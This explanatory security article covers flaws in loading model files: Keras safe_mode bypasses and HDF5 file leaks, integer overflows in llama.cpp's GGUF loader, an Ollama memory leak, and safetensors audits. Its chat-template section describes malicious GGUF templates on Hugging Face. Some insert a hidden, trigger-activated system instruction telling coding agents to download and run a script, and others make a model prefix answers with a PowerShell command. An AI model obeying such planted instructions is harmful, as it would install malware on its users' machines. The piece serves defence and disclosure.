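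Keras's own components could still be dangerous. HiddenLayer's *Unsafe deserialization function leads to code execution when loading a Keras model* (2025) reports a flaw in `TorchModuleWrapper`, a layer that lets a Keras model contain a PyTorch one. In Keras 3.11.0 to 3.11.2, this layer took a pickle from `config.json` and loaded it with PyTorch's restriction turned off. Someone who chose Keras to avoid pickle files could therefore still load one, even with `safe_mode=True`.

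All these fixes also depended on Keras running the checks, which it didn't do for .h5 files (CVE-2025-9905). For files ending in .h5 or .hdf5, `load_model` called an older loading routine without passing on the `safe_mode` setting. The simplest attack, bytecode in a Lambda layer, therefore worked as it had before version 2.13. Keras gave no warning, even when the user had set `safe_mode=True`. The person who reported the flaw asked several colleagues, all security researchers, what they would expect to happen, and none expected Keras to ignore the setting.

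Google's security team at first declined to fix the problem. According to Digregorio and colleagues, the team told them not to rely on `safe_mode` for that level of protection and called it "maybe a poor name". The Keras developers then fixed the problem in version 3.11.3 by applying the setting to .h5 files as well. GitLab's *CVE-2025-9905* (2025) lists the affected versions as 3.0.0 up to 3.11.3, but according to CERT/CC's note, versions from 2.13 onwards do not check .h5 files either. The list could therefore mislead someone who still uses Keras 2, and a vulnerability scanner may not match this CVE on a machine that has the same weakness.

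Researchers have continued to find gaps. OSV's *CVE-2026-1462* (2026) describes a layer that loads an external TensorFlow SavedModel even with `safe_mode` on, which lets an attacker's code run when someone uses the model. Corgea explains that in CVE-2026-12481, Keras treated an unset `safe_mode` as off. An ordinary call to `load_model` turns it on, but programs that rebuild or copy individual layers often leave it unset. Corgea's reading of the source code suggests that versions 3.14.0 and 3.14.1 are vulnerable, and that 3.15.0 treats anything except an explicit "off" as "on". INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12484* (2026) reports a similar fault in version 3.15.0 when a program calls `TorchModuleWrapper` directly.

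Leaving `safe_mode` on is still worthwhile because it blocks the attack that takes the least skill. But to make it fully effective, its developers would have to anticipate every harmful action a file could trigger in a large and flexible library, and its record gives little reason to expect that they now have.

Versions that lack the fixes are also widely used. Digregorio and colleagues found that Keras 3.9.0 was downloaded 3.7 million times in the three weeks after its release, while the six most popular Keras 2 versions were downloaded about 4.7 million times in total over the same period. Roughly 2.2 million of those Keras 2 downloads were of versions 2.10 to 2.12, which have no `safe_mode`. Automated systems account for an unknown share of the downloads, so the counts don't show how many people use each version.

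### Reading files and addresses during a load

A Keras model can also make the loader fetch data that the model's author has no right to see. These attacks run no foreign code, so blocking Lambda layers does not stop them.

One route uses the architecture description, which can include a `StringLookup` layer that converts words into numbers. The layer's vocabulary setting can be either a list of words or the path of a file that contains them. NVD's *CVE-2025-12058 Detail* explains that an attacker could set the path to any file the victim's account can read. Keras would copy the file's contents into the model, where anyone with the model could retrieve them as vocabulary. The path could also be a web address, which would make the victim's machine send a request to it. This attack, called server-side request forgery, matters most on servers, because they can often reach internal services that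 outsiders can't.

An HDF5 dataset can keep its values in another file, using a feature called external storage. The dataset specifies the file's path, a starting position and a number of bytes, and the HDF5 library reads the values from there. Scientists use this to describe large raw data files without copying them. Keras followed such references when it loaded weights, a flaw that OSV lists as CVE-2026-1669.

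OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2546* (2026) shows how the stolen data comes out. The test model has one Dense layer with 32 outputs, which computes

output = input × weights + bias

where the bias is a list of 32 numbers that the layer adds at the end. The attacker replaces the bias with a reference to 128 bytes of a file on the victim's machine. Keras reads them as 32 numbers of four bytes each. When someone then gives the model an input of zero, the multiplication yields zero and the output is exactly the bias. Converting those 32 numbers back to bytes reveals the text of the file. A larger layer could hold a whole private key. Saving the model again copies the bytes into the new file.

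The fix made Keras reject datasets with external storage, but HDF5 has several features that refer to other files. According to Debian's security tracker, the new check did not cover virtual datasets, which assemble their values from datasets elsewhere. HDF5 also has external links, which make a group or dataset in another file appear as part of the current one. Keras had functions that reject these links, but OSV's *CVE-2026-9335* (2026) reports that `load_weights` and `KerasFileEditor` did not call those functions. `KerasFileEditor` is a tool for examining and changing weights files, so someone using it to inspect a suspicious file could trigger the leak.

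The advisories describe the virtual-dataset and external-link flaws as exposing only other HDF5 files. They are therefore less serious than the external-storage flaw, which can expose a password file, but a company's unreleased weights or research data may well be stored in HDF5.

| Flaw | Published | What the attacker puts in the model | What Keras may read | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-12058 | October 2025 | A vocabulary path in a `StringLookup` layer | Local files and network addresses | 3.12.0 |
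| CVE-2026-1669 | February 2026 | A dataset with external storage | Any file the account can read | 3.12.1 and 3.13.2 |
| CVE-2026-12480 | July 2026 | A virtual dataset | Other HDF5 files | 3.12.2 and 3.14.1 |
| CVE-2026-9335 | August 2026 | An external link | Other HDF5 files | 3.12.3 and 3.15.0 |

The version for CVE-2025-12058 comes from GitLab's *CVE-2025-12058* (2025). Keras maintains version 3.12 alongside newer ones, so a higher version number is not always safer. For example, 3.12.3 has fixes that 3.13.2 lacks. Anyone who loads weights from outside sources should use 3.12.3 if they stay on the 3.12 series, and 3.15.0 or later otherwise.

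### What users believe about safe settings

Digregorio and colleagues asked whether popular tools for sharing models are as secure as their documentation suggests, and whether users can tell. They examined five frameworks (TensorFlow, Keras, PyTorch, scikit-learn and XGBoost) and five hubs (Hugging Face, Kaggle Models, PyTorch Hub, TensorFlow Hub and Keras Hub), which they chose mainly from a large 2022 survey of practitioners. They first classified each one from its documentation. They then searched by hand for flaws in the source code of Keras and the scikit-learn library Skops, because both claim to load complete models securely.

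Their Skops findings suggest that Keras's problems are not unique to Keras. In one, Skops asked the user to approve a function under one name and then ran a different function, because the check and the loader read different parts of the entry. In another, a Skops tool that writes model documentation used joblib, which relies on pickle, to open any file that was not a ZIP archive, without telling the user. This closely resembles how Keras ignored `safe_mode` for .h5 files. The Skops developers now require users to permit pickle explicitly.

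The researchers also uploaded their attack files to Hugging Face, with the company's permission, several weeks after the CVEs became public. The hub labelled the CVE-2025-1550 file as unsafe, though only one of its four scanners had detected the attack. It also labelled models with harmless Lambda layers as unsafe. It labelled two malicious Skops files "Safe" because none of the scanners supported that format.

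The researchers recruited survey respondents through social media and direct contact, without mentioning that the study was about security. The analysis covers only the 53 of 62 respondents who had experience loading or sharing models. These 53 rated from 1 to 10 how comfortable they would be running each of four short scripts, two for Keras and two for PyTorch, on a shared model.

| Setting in the script | Average comfort | Worried about arbitrary code execution |
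|---|---|---|
| Keras, `safe_mode=False` | 4.5 | 44 of 53 |
| Keras, `safe_mode=True` | 7.8 | 8 of 53 |
| PyTorch, `weights_only=False` | 5.9 | 28 of 53 |
| PyTorch, `weights_only=True` | 7.0 | 13 of 53 |

Some of the change between settings is reasonable, since both settings block simple attacks. But only eight people, half of them cybersecurity specialists, worried about code execution with `safe_mode=True`, at a time when the researchers had three ways to run code despite it. The names of the settings also seem to have mattered. `safe_mode=False` and `weights_only=False` both let a file run any code, yet far more people worried about the Keras setting, perhaps because its name contains a warning. Of the 53 people, 39 said a hub with built-in scanning would make them more comfortable.

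The sample is too small, and too dependent on who happened to answer, to give reliable percentages for practitioners in general. But the gap between 44 and 8 is wide enough that the direction of the effect is probably real. Digregorio and colleagues argue that developers should stop calling such settings "safe" and describe what they block, which also matters to anyone who writes security rules.

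### What to do with an old .h5 model

It helps to find out what the file contains before Keras opens it. The Python library h5py can read an HDF5 file without rebuilding a model, and this command prints the architecture description if there is one:

```
python -c "import h5py; print(h5py.File('old.h5', 'r').attrs.get('model_config'))"
```

If it prints `None`, the file probably holds only weights. Otherwise, the text lists every layer. The class name `Lambda` means the file may contain bytecode or name a function to call, and any unfamiliar class name is worth looking up in the Keras documentation. h5py can also show whether a dataset uses external storage (its `external` property) or is virtual (`is_virtual`), and whether an entry is a link to another file. OSV recommends this check for external references before loading weights. If the file comes from a stranger, even this inspection is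 best done on an isolated machine, since the HDF5 library may have memory-safety bugs.

The best option, for someone who has the code that built the model, is to create the model by running that code and then call `load_weights` on the .h5 file. Keras then takes the architecture from the code and ignores the description in the file, so a Lambda layer hidden there never runs. The references to other files remain a risk, but an up-to-date version of Keras and the h5py check both reduce it.

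If the code is lost but the file has no Lambda layers or unfamiliar classes, the owner can load the whole model once on an isolated machine, using a current version of Keras and `safe_mode=True`, then save it in a newer format and archive the original. Some old models load only in Keras 2, which does not check .h5 files, so isolation is the only protection for them. CERT/CC advises keeping anything of value out of a sandbox that runs versions before 2.13.

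A Lambda layer in a team's own model is usually harmless but inconvenient. Corgea recommends replacing it with a named layer class, which keeps the code in the team's source files and only the layer's settings in the model file. It is better to do this soon, because the bytecode may fail to run on a newer version of Python than the one that produced it. If nobody remembers what the function did, a programmer can decode the text and disassemble the bytecode without executing it.

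If a stranger's model needs a Lambda layer, the user should ask the author for the source code and a weights-only file. If the author doesn't reply, the user can only find a different model or treat this one as an untrusted program and run it in isolation each time it loads. Re-saving the model with the Lambda layer intact would pass the same code on to the next user. Before publishing a re-saved copy of any model from an unknown source, or giving strangers access to the model's outputs, the user should check that the original weights file had no references to other files.

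## Loading GGUF files

GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, an open-source C and C++ program that runs language models on ordinary computers. Cyera's *Local AI Security Fragility*, a summary of research by a data-security company, lists Ollama, LM Studio, Jan and GPT4All among the applications built on llama.cpp, so a flaw in its file-reading code can affect their users too. A GGUF file contains no pickle opcodes or Python bytecode. Most of the flaws below come from loaders that used numbers from the file without checking them. A separate danger comes from the chat template, a short script that many GGUF files contain as text.

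### The layout of a GGUF file

The format's specification, *gguf.md*, is part of ggml, the library that does llama.cpp's calculations. It puts everything needed to load a model into one file. The first 24 bytes hold the letters GGUF, the format version, the number of tensors and the number of metadata entries. The metadata follows as key-value pairs. For example, the value of `general.architecture` is the kind of model to build. Other entries hold the author's name, the licence or the vocabulary.

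A description of each tensor follows the metadata. It gives the tensor's name, dimensions, number type and offset, which is the distance from the start of the tensor data to the tensor's first value. Zero bytes then fill the space up to the next multiple of the alignment, which is 32 bytes unless the metadata sets a different value. The tensor values come next.

A tiny file with one metadata entry and one tensor would look like this, with byte positions numbered from zero.

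| Bytes | Part | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 0–23 | Header | "GGUF", version 3, one tensor, one metadata entry |
| 24–68 | Key-value metadata | `general.architecture` = "llama" |
| 69–121 | Tensor description | `output.weight`, 64 × 64, two-byte numbers, offset 0 |
| 122–127 | Alignment padding | Six zero bytes, since 128 is the next multiple of 32 |
| 128–8,319 | Tensor data | 4,096 numbers of two bytes each |

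The tensor description doesn't include the tensor's size in bytes, so the loader must calculate it from the dimensions and the number type. Here, 64 × 64 numbers at 2 bytes each take 8,192 bytes. Adding the 128 bytes before the data gives 8,320, the length of the whole file. A well-written loader compares this total with the file's actual length and rejects a file that is too short.

The specification limits a tensor to four dimensions, its name to 64 bytes, and a metadata key to 65,535 bytes. But each dimension and each string length is a 64-bit number, so a file of a few hundred bytes can describe a tensor larger than the memory of any computer.

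### How a false number becomes a memory error

A Python or Go program normally stops with an error if it tries to read or write outside an array. C and C++ leave that check to the programmer, and if the check is missing or wrong, the program reads or overwrites whatever comes next in memory.

While a model loads, the program requests blocks of memory from a shared area called the heap. A tensor's block may lie just before a block with other objects, some of which contain the addresses of functions the program will call later. If the loader writes past the end of the tensor's block, bytes from the file can replace one of these addresses. The next call that uses that address then goes to a location the attacker chose.

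After triggering a memory error, an attacker usually still needs a second weakness that reveals where useful code lies, because modern operating systems place programs at random addresses. In *Breaking Local AI Runtimes*, Cyera researchers Tokarev and Itach (2026) report getting around this randomisation and running code of their choice inside an Android app based on llama.cpp's sample code. They used a different kind of memory error and not a malicious GGUF file, but their result makes it hard to dismiss memory errors in llama.cpp as mere crashes.

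However, a crash is the easiest result to cause. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-65315* (2026) describes a flaw in which Ollama reserved memory based on lengths and counts in a GGUF file without checking them against the file's size. A file smaller than one kilobyte could make Ollama request more memory than the machine had and crash the whole server.

### The overflow, worked through

A program may fail to reject an absurdly large size because of integer overflow. A computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, and a number too large for those bits can end up stored as a smaller one. For example, a one-byte counter can hold values from 0 to 255. If the true value is 260, the counter keeps only the remainder after division by 256, which is 4.

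Sizes in a GGUF loader usually take up 64 bits, so the program keeps the remainder after division by 2^64. Suppose a tensor's dimensions multiply out to 2^64 + 4,194,304 bytes:

```
largest 64-bit value     18,446,744,073,709,551,615
size the tensor needs    18,446,744,073,713,745,920
size the program keeps                    4,194,304
```

The tensor needs more than 18 exabytes, but the program stores its size as 4,194,304 bytes (4 MiB) and reserves a block of that size. A check that the size is reasonable also passes, because 4 MiB is reasonable. Later code that processes the tensor row by row uses the original dimensions, so it runs past the end of the block after the first 4 MiB. The attacker may need to supply only a few hundred bytes in the right place, not 18 exabytes.

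Programmers can prevent this by checking that b is no larger than (2^64 − 1) / a before multiplying a × b, which ensures that the result fits into 64 bits. Additions need a similar check, including the small ones that account for padding. The loader must do this everywhere it calculates a size from the file, because one missing check can leave it vulnerable despite the others.

### Overflows in llama.cpp

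Researchers have found errors of this kind in llama.cpp for years. In *GGML GGUF File Format Vulnerabilities*, the software developer Simon Willison relays a 2024 finding by the security researcher Neil Archibald that the library did too little to validate its input files. Archibald reported the flaws on 23 January, and the developers released patches six days later.

OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025) reports an overflow in the function that opens a GGUF file and prepares memory for its contents. The overflow could make llama.cpp read and write outside the proper area of the heap. The developers corrected the function, but NVD's *CVE-2026-27940 Detail* (2026) explains that they missed some places in the same source file. An attacker could still make the size calculation overflow. llama.cpp would then reserve too little memory and copy at least 528 bytes of the attacker's data past the end of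 it.

CVE-2026-33298 most closely matches the worked example. It was an overflow in `ggml_nbytes`, the function that calculates how many bytes a tensor occupies. VulDB's entry on the flaw (2026) quotes the official description, which says that certain dimensions made the function return 4 MB when the correct answer was in exabytes. Other parts of llama.cpp relied on this function to decide whether a tensor was safe to process, so the overflow also defeated that check.

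Loaders should check metadata as carefully as tensor sizes. OSV's *CVE-2025-49847* (2025) describes a buffer overflow in the code that loads a model's vocabulary, the list of text fragments the model uses for input and output.

| Flaw | Published | Where the error was | First safe build |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-49847 | June 2025 | Loading the vocabulary | b5662 |
| CVE-2025-53630 | July 2025 | Opening the file and reserving memory | The one after b5853, the last that OSV lists as affected |
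| CVE-2026-27940 | March 2026 | The same function, in places the first fix missed | b8146 |
| CVE-2026-33298 | March 2026 | Calculating a tensor's size | b7824 |

The severity scores for these flaws can mislead. OSV scores CVE-2025-53630 at 8.9 out of 10, assuming an attack over the network that needs no action from a user, as on a server that loads uploaded models. Intruder, a vulnerability-monitoring service, lists CVE-2026-27940 at 7.8, assuming that someone on the machine has to open the file, as when a person tries out a download. The two flaws are in the same function and do much the same thing, and much of the difference in score comes from these assumptions about how people use llama.cpp.

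None of these records describes an attack that took control of a computer through a GGUF file. VulDB listed no known exploit for CVE-2026-33298, and the official text mentions code execution only as a possibility. There is good evidence that these flaws can corrupt memory. Using that corruption to execute code is plausible but has not been publicly demonstrated.

### Disputed and unfinished reports

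llama.cpp's *Security Policy* asks researchers to report flaws privately, allow at least 90 days for a fix and attach a working demonstration. The maintainers, who are volunteers, reject reports written entirely by AI. They also exclude some kinds of fault, such as bugs in the bundled server that only make it stop responding. On 11 January 2026 they adopted a change to the policy, ngxson (2026), in *security*, whose stated purpose was to narrow what the project considers a vulnerability.

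On 15 May 2026, someone sent six claimed flaws to oss-security, a public mailing list for open-source security. According to the timeline in oss-security's *Security Advisory* (2026), the author discovered and published them on the same day, which left the maintainers no time to respond before publication. The author attached demonstration code, and both files in the report fall within the policy's scope. The maintainers do not appear to have publicly confirmed or denied the claims.

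The only flaw rated critical concerns the alignment value. The author writes that the loader accepts any power of two, however large, and that a huge value causes an overflow on 32-bit systems. Most computers that run language models are 64-bit, where the same calculation would fit, so "critical" looks like an overstatement. The suggested fix would still allow an alignment of 4, although the specification requires a multiple of 8.

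Two of the other claims deserve attention even though they are unconfirmed. One is that the loader allows text strings of up to a gigabyte, which could exhaust a machine's memory. The other is that the project's Python reader doesn't enforce the C++ code's limit of four dimensions. People use the Python reader to inspect and convert files, so someone might trigger the fault while checking whether a model is safe. Tech Times' *llama.cpp GGUF Parser Flaws* notes that none of the six has a CVE number, so tools that match installed software against CVE lists would not report them. Running the Python tools on an isolated machine is sensible, but the post is weak evidence that every installation has a critical flaw.

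Tokarev and Itach's ten llama.cpp flaws are better documented, with CVE numbers and detailed explanations. But the researchers could not complete the disclosure process with the maintainers, so VulnCheck, a vulnerability-intelligence company, assigned the numbers instead. Cyera says several reports were closed without a fix. When the researchers checked build b9445 on 1 June 2026, five of the flaws were still unpatched, and they published their own patches for those five. This is the researchers' own account, and Cyera sells security products, but anyone can compare the patches with the code.

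The two most severe of the ten affect llama-server, the web server that comes with llama.cpp, and don't involve GGUF files. They arise when the operator has configured the server to unload the model after a period without requests. If a request arrives during the unloading, the server may use memory it has already released. Leaving this option off avoids the problem.

### A false tensor shape in Ollama

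Ollama is written mainly in Go, which normally prevents reads outside an array. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) explains that CVE-2026-7482 got past this protection because Ollama used Go's `unsafe` package in the code that converts a model from one number type to another. The package turns off Go's memory checks for speed or low-level work.

During conversion, Ollama multiplied a tensor's dimensions to work out how many numbers to read, but didn't check whether the file contained that many. In Cyera's demonstration, the file described a tensor of a million numbers but contained only a fraction of them, so Ollama also copied the memory past the end of the data into a new model file. The multiplication was correct, unlike in the llama.cpp overflows.

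*Bleeding Llama* (Suiche, 2026), a post that Matt Suiche's AI agent wrote for his blog, says that the C++ loader in ggml compares every read with the number of bytes left in the file, and that Ollama's Go version lost this check. The agent's account of the leak differs from Cyera's, so the post is not a reliable source for the details. Still, it suggests that rewriting a parser in a safer language can introduce a flaw that the original didn't have.

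Cyera recovered users' prompts, system prompts and environment variables from the new model. If programmers connect a coding assistant to Ollama, the contents of their files and the output of their tools also pass through the server's memory. Cyera says an attacker could extract the entire heap. Its demonstration covered only a million two-byte numbers, or about 2 MB, but on a busy server that much text can include many conversations.

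An attacker had to reach an Ollama server running a version before 0.17.1, have it build a model from an uploaded file, and then have it send the result out. None of these steps required a login. Whether outsiders could reach the server depended on its settings, and sources disagree about the default. Cyera writes that Ollama accepts connections from every network by default. The CVE record, which the security company Tenable reproduces, gives the default as 127.0.0.1, an address that only programs on the same machine can use, and attributes the exposure to operators who changed this setting. If the record is right, a laptop running Ollama with its default settings was not exposed to the internet. Cyera estimates that about 300,000 Ollama servers were reachable from the internet in May 2026, but it doesn't say how many still ran a vulnerable version.

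Ollama's own account of the flaw is a short commit message in a mirror of the project's *Commit graph*. In it, the developer Bruce MacDonald describes a change of 24 February 2026 that checks whether tensor sizes match the shape during model creation, but he doesn't mention security. Cyera had reported the flaw on 2 February, and on 25 February Ollama acknowledged it and asked the researcher to obtain a CVE number independently. NewMaxx (2026), in *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE*, dates the release of the fixed version to the same day.

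The vulnerability did not get a CVE number until 1 May. MITRE, the organisation that runs the CVE system, had left the request unresolved for weeks, and a company called Echo assigned the number instead. For two months, operators could install the fix but had little reason to think it urgent, a problem the researcher had warned Ollama about.

CVE-2026-5757, the similar flaw that the CERT Coordination Center described in April, may have the same fix. In its note, the centre recommended the kind of check that Ollama had already added in February. But the centre couldn't reach Ollama, and it reported in the note, last revised on 22 April, that no patch was available. Nobody has publicly confirmed whether version 0.17.1 fixes both flaws.

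### Chat templates

A chat template combines the system prompt, the user's messages and the model's earlier replies into one continuous piece of text, in the form the model learned in training. The template is a small program in Jinja2, a language that web developers use to fill in pages, and it can repeat steps, test conditions and insert text. GGUF files store it as text under the metadata key `tokenizer.chat_template`, so their metadata contains instructions even though their tensors do not.

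In 2024 this led to code execution in llama-cpp-python, a package for using llama.cpp from Python. As with FlexTok, the library executed text stored beside the weights. It processed templates with Jinja2's ordinary engine, which lets a template reach Python's own objects, so a malicious template could run commands on the machine when someone chatted with the model. The developers fixed the flaw, CVE-2024-34359, in version 0.2.72 by switching to Jinja2's sandboxed engine.

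C++ programs such as llama.cpp process templates in a restricted engine that doesn't use Python, so those attacks don't work there. But a template determines what the model reads, so it can still do harm from inside the engine by adding an instruction that never appears in the chat window. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, credits the company Pillar Security with demonstrating this in July 2025. Later researchers tested the attack on 18 models and four inference engines, sometimes with instructions that stayed inactive until a certain phrase appeared. Models in other formats have the same weakness because they also use templates, which they keep in a separate file.

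### The Malspark scan

Düzgün, who writes for the security site Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. The scan found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts, with a combined 2,428 downloads by the next day. The article's title refers to victims, but Hugging Face counts downloads, and Düzgün accepts that fewer people may have been affected.

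An account called Mir2k had published two of the models. Each file contained a Windows remote access trojan after the last tensor. llama.cpp reads only the parts of the file that the header and tensor descriptions point to, so the extra bytes don't affect the model or cause a warning. On 26 November the account replaced both templates. The new ones contained an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a PowerShell command. If the user ran the command, it would extract the trojan from the model file and start it.

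The other three models came from the account timdedid and targeted coding agents, programs that let a model run commands on a computer. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026), a news report on the scan, adds that the trigger was the phrase "What is". When a user's message contained it, the template inserted a false system instruction to download and run a script. Nobody recovered the program the script was meant to install.

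ThreatRoundup notes that loading any of these files does nothing by itself. The first attack works only if a user pastes a command from the model into PowerShell, and the second requires an agent with permission to run commands. The two Mir2k models account for 1,946 of the downloads, and anyone who downloaded them before 26 November received the trojan without the template that launches it. The number of infected computers could therefore be far below 2,428, and neither article reports a confirmed victim.

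Five models in 3.27 million repositories is about one in 655,000. That figure covers only GGUF models that were online on one day and that Düzgün's tool could recognise, so it is weak evidence about malicious pickle files or uploads that Hugging Face had already removed. The findings come from one researcher, who promotes a free detection tool in the same article. ThreatRoundup summarises the article but did not repeat the scan. However, Düzgün published file fingerprints and detection rules that others can use to check the main claims.

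It is unclear what happened to the models afterwards. Düzgün reported that all five were still online on 27 November. ThreatRoundup repeated this on 2 December but did not give their status on that date.

### A procedure for operators

1. Find every program that loads GGUF files and update each one. LM Studio, Jan and similar applications may include their own copy of llama.cpp, so updating llama.cpp separately doesn't help them. Build b8146 or later has the four fixes in the table above, but the newest build is a better choice given the flaws still open in June. Ollama needs to be at least version 0.17.1.

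2. Update Ollama by hand on Windows. The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026) reports that the Windows version doesn't verify the signature of an update before installing it, so an attacker who can interfere with the update traffic could install a different program. This was unpatched in May 2026, and the reports disagree on whether the affected versions end at 0.17.5 or 0.22.0. The advice at the time was to turn off automatic updates and remove Ollama's shortcut from the Startup folder.

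3. Limit who can reach the server. Set `OLLAMA_HOST` to 127.0.0.1 if only one machine uses it. For a shared server, put a proxy that requires a login in front of it and block port 11434 from outside. llama.cpp's maintainers advise against using llama-server on an untrusted network at all.

4. Let only a few named people add models. Most users only need to send messages, so the proxy can refuse their requests to upload, create or push a model. Restricting the server's outgoing connections also helps, because a leak like the one in Ollama is useless to an attacker who can't retrieve the new file.

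5. Open and convert unfamiliar files on an isolated machine that holds no keys or private conversations. Conversion deserves the same caution as loading, since both of the Ollama leaks occurred there.

6. Read the chat template before anyone uses the model. With the project's `gguf` package installed, this command prints it without running it:

```
python -c "import gguf; f = gguf.GGUFReader('model.gguf').get_field('tokenizer.chat_template'); print(bytes(f.parts[-1]).decode())"
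```

A normal chat template loops through the messages, marks who wrote each one and may describe the available tools. Some also contain a short default system prompt. Shell commands, web addresses, long encoded strings and conditions that look for particular words in the user's message are reasons to reject the file. Comparing the template with the one the model's original developer published also helps. With the option `--chat-template-file`, llama.cpp can use a reviewed template from a separate file instead of the one in the model.

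7. Keep the reviewed file and record its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Mir2k's templates were harmless when the account first uploaded them, so a review of the first version would have found nothing wrong with them. Every new download needs its own review.

8. If an Ollama server older than 0.17.1 was reachable from the internet, replace every key and token in its environment and treat the conversations it handled as potentially disclosed. Updating the program stops further leaks through this flaw, but it can't recover a model file that the server has already sent away.

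## Converting weights to safetensors

A safetensors file holds named tensors and a small amount of text. The architecture, tokeniser and chat template normally go in separate files, which is less convenient than GGUF's single file but gives the loader far less to interpret.

### One file, byte by byte

docs.rs' *Crate safetensors* describes the layout. The first eight bytes give the header's length as a whole number, with the lowest-value byte first. The header is JSON text that starts with `{` and may end with spaces. It gives each tensor's name, number type, shape and byte offsets, which are the positions where its values begin and end. docs.rs specifies that offsets count from the start of the tensor data, not from the start of the file. The raw values fill the rest of the file.

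A tensor of 1,000 by 1,000 16-bit numbers has a million values of two bytes each, so it takes 2,000,000 bytes. If its name is "weight", the header looks like this:

```
{"weight":{"dtype":"F16","shape":[1000,1000],"data_offsets":[0,2000000]}}
```

The text is 73 bytes long, and the library adds seven spaces to reach a multiple of eight.

| Bytes | Part | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | Header length | 80 |
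| 8–80 | Header | The JSON text above |
| 81–87 | Padding | Seven spaces |
| 88–2,000,087 | Tensor data | 1,000,000 numbers of two bytes each |

The reference loader is a Rust library, and docs.rs' *safetensors/tensor.rs* contains the code that checks a file. For this example, the loader does the following:

1. It reads the header length, 80. It would reject a header longer than 100,000,000 bytes, or one that runs past the end of the file.
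2. It checks that the next 80 bytes are valid text and valid JSON with the expected fields.
3. It checks that the first tensor starts at offset 0. Any further tensor would have to start exactly where the previous one ended, so tensors can't overlap or leave gaps.
4. It multiplies 1,000 × 1,000 × 16 bits and divides by 8, which gives 2,000,000 bytes. If a multiplication overflowed, the loader would stop with an error.
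5. It compares this size with the distance between the two offsets, 2,000,000 − 0.
6. It adds 8 + 80 + 2,000,000 and compares the total, 2,000,088, with the length of the file. One byte too many or too few causes an error.

The check for an opening `{` is disabled in this code, although the format requires that character. The JSON check still rejects nearly anything else in that position.

### Attacks that the format removes

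Unlike a pickle, a safetensors header can't name or call a function, and the loader uses it only to find and label numbers. This blocks the attacks that work on pickle files and Keras Lambda layers. The header also can't refer to another file, which prevents the HDF5 leaks. A false shape like the one in the Ollama attack fails the size comparison. According to PyTorch, the limit on header length stops a malformed file from exhausting memory while the loader reads the header.

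The length check would also reject a file with a program appended after the last tensor, as in the malicious Mir2k models. An attacker can get around the check by listing the program's bytes in the header as one more tensor. The loader won't run them, but another program could extract them later, so a tensor that the architecture doesn't use is worth inspecting.

The header may also contain free text in an optional `__metadata__` entry. The loader only passes this text on, but a library that executes it can again let a malicious file run code, as FlexTok did.

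### The 2023 audit

Hugging Face, together with Stability AI and EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open language models, hired the security company Trail of Bits to audit the safetensors library. Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues (2023), in *EleutherAI, Hugging Face Safetensors Library Security Assessment*, report that two consultants examined the library from 20 to 24 March 2023 and found ten problems: three of medium severity, three low, three informational and one of undetermined severity.

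One medium-severity problem was that the loader ignored extra data after the last tensor. An attacker could append a Keras model to a safetensors file, and two programs could load different models from it. The auditors also made their PDF report a valid ZIP archive containing four example files. Hugging Face responded by making the loader reject trailing data.

Another problem was an integer overflow in the size calculation, similar to the one in llama.cpp. The consequences were milder because Rust stops a program that tries to read outside an array, so the auditors expected a crash rather than corrupted memory. The remaining medium-severity problem was a lack of tests with malicious input. Hugging Face fixed the overflow and added tests.

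The auditors also warned that programs could interpret a header differently if it lists the same name twice. The reference library rejected such a file, while Python's usual JSON parser keeps the last entry and a popular Go parser keeps the first. The same file could therefore produce different weights in different programs. Hugging Face improved the documentation, but the format still uses JSON, which the auditors had recommended replacing, and still lacks the identifying signature they wanted at the start of each file.

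By 26 April, Hugging Face had resolved nine of the ten problems. It kept support for tensors with no values because PyTorch produces them.

In a one-week audit of safetensors, two people found no way to run code through the loader, but they warned that their list of findings might be incomplete. Before the fixes, they rated the library's memory safety "strong" but its arithmetic and its handling of input data "weak". These results support a narrower claim than the title of EleutherAI's announcement, *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*.

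### Flaws in other loaders

Later reports suggest that the auditors were right to worry about separate implementations. *Integer Overflow in safetensors-cpp Enables Heap Buffer Overflow via Malicious Model Files* describes a flaw in a C++ version of the library. Its example is a 128-byte file with a tensor of shape 4,194,305 × 4,194,305 × 211,106,198,978,564. The product of these dimensions is about 3.7 × 10^27, but its remainder after division by 2^64 is 4. Four four-byte numbers take 16 bytes, which matches the data in the file, so safetensors-cpp accepts it.

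Loading the file did not corrupt memory by itself. The author wrote a test program that reserved 16 bytes and then looped over the declared shape, writing past the end of that space. Any real application that does the same would be vulnerable, but the author doesn't name one. The reference library rejects the file with an overflow error.

Two other reports describe less serious faults. *safetensors-cpp (syoyo) heap-buffer-overflow READ in csafetensors_get_tensor_data PoC* describes an out-of-bounds memory read that can happen if a program skips the library's validation function. Its author found no real program that uses this part of the library. In *fastsafetensors header DoS*, a file of about 80 bytes with an invalid number type crashes the separate loader fastsafetensors, which the model servers vLLM and SGLang use if an operator selects it.

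These three reports come from individual researchers, though the first two include enough detail for others to repeat the tests. None of them concerns the reference library, so a security reviewer should ask which loader a product uses as well as which format it accepts.

### Adoption and governance

*Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) calls safetensors the default format for distributing models on Hugging Face's hub and reports that "tens of thousands of models" use it. That figure comes from the format's maintainers and is vague for a hub with millions of repositories. The pickle-only repositories in the survey by Kellas and colleagues better indicate what remains to be converted.

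On 8 April 2026 the safetensors project moved to the PyTorch Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. The Linux Foundation now holds the trademark and the code repository. Two Hugging Face employees still lead the daily work and sit on the steering committee. The file format did not change. The maintainers are working with the PyTorch team so that PyTorch may use safetensors to save models, but PyTorch's ordinary save function still uses pickle by default.

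### Why conversion needs a sandbox

A program must load a pickle file to convert it, and loading can run any malicious code in the file. The auditors found that Hugging Face's conversion script loaded PyTorch files without the `weights_only` restriction. They described how an attacker might use the script to run code on the hub, but they didn't know whether the hub used it. Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation message, and the auditors considered the problem resolved.

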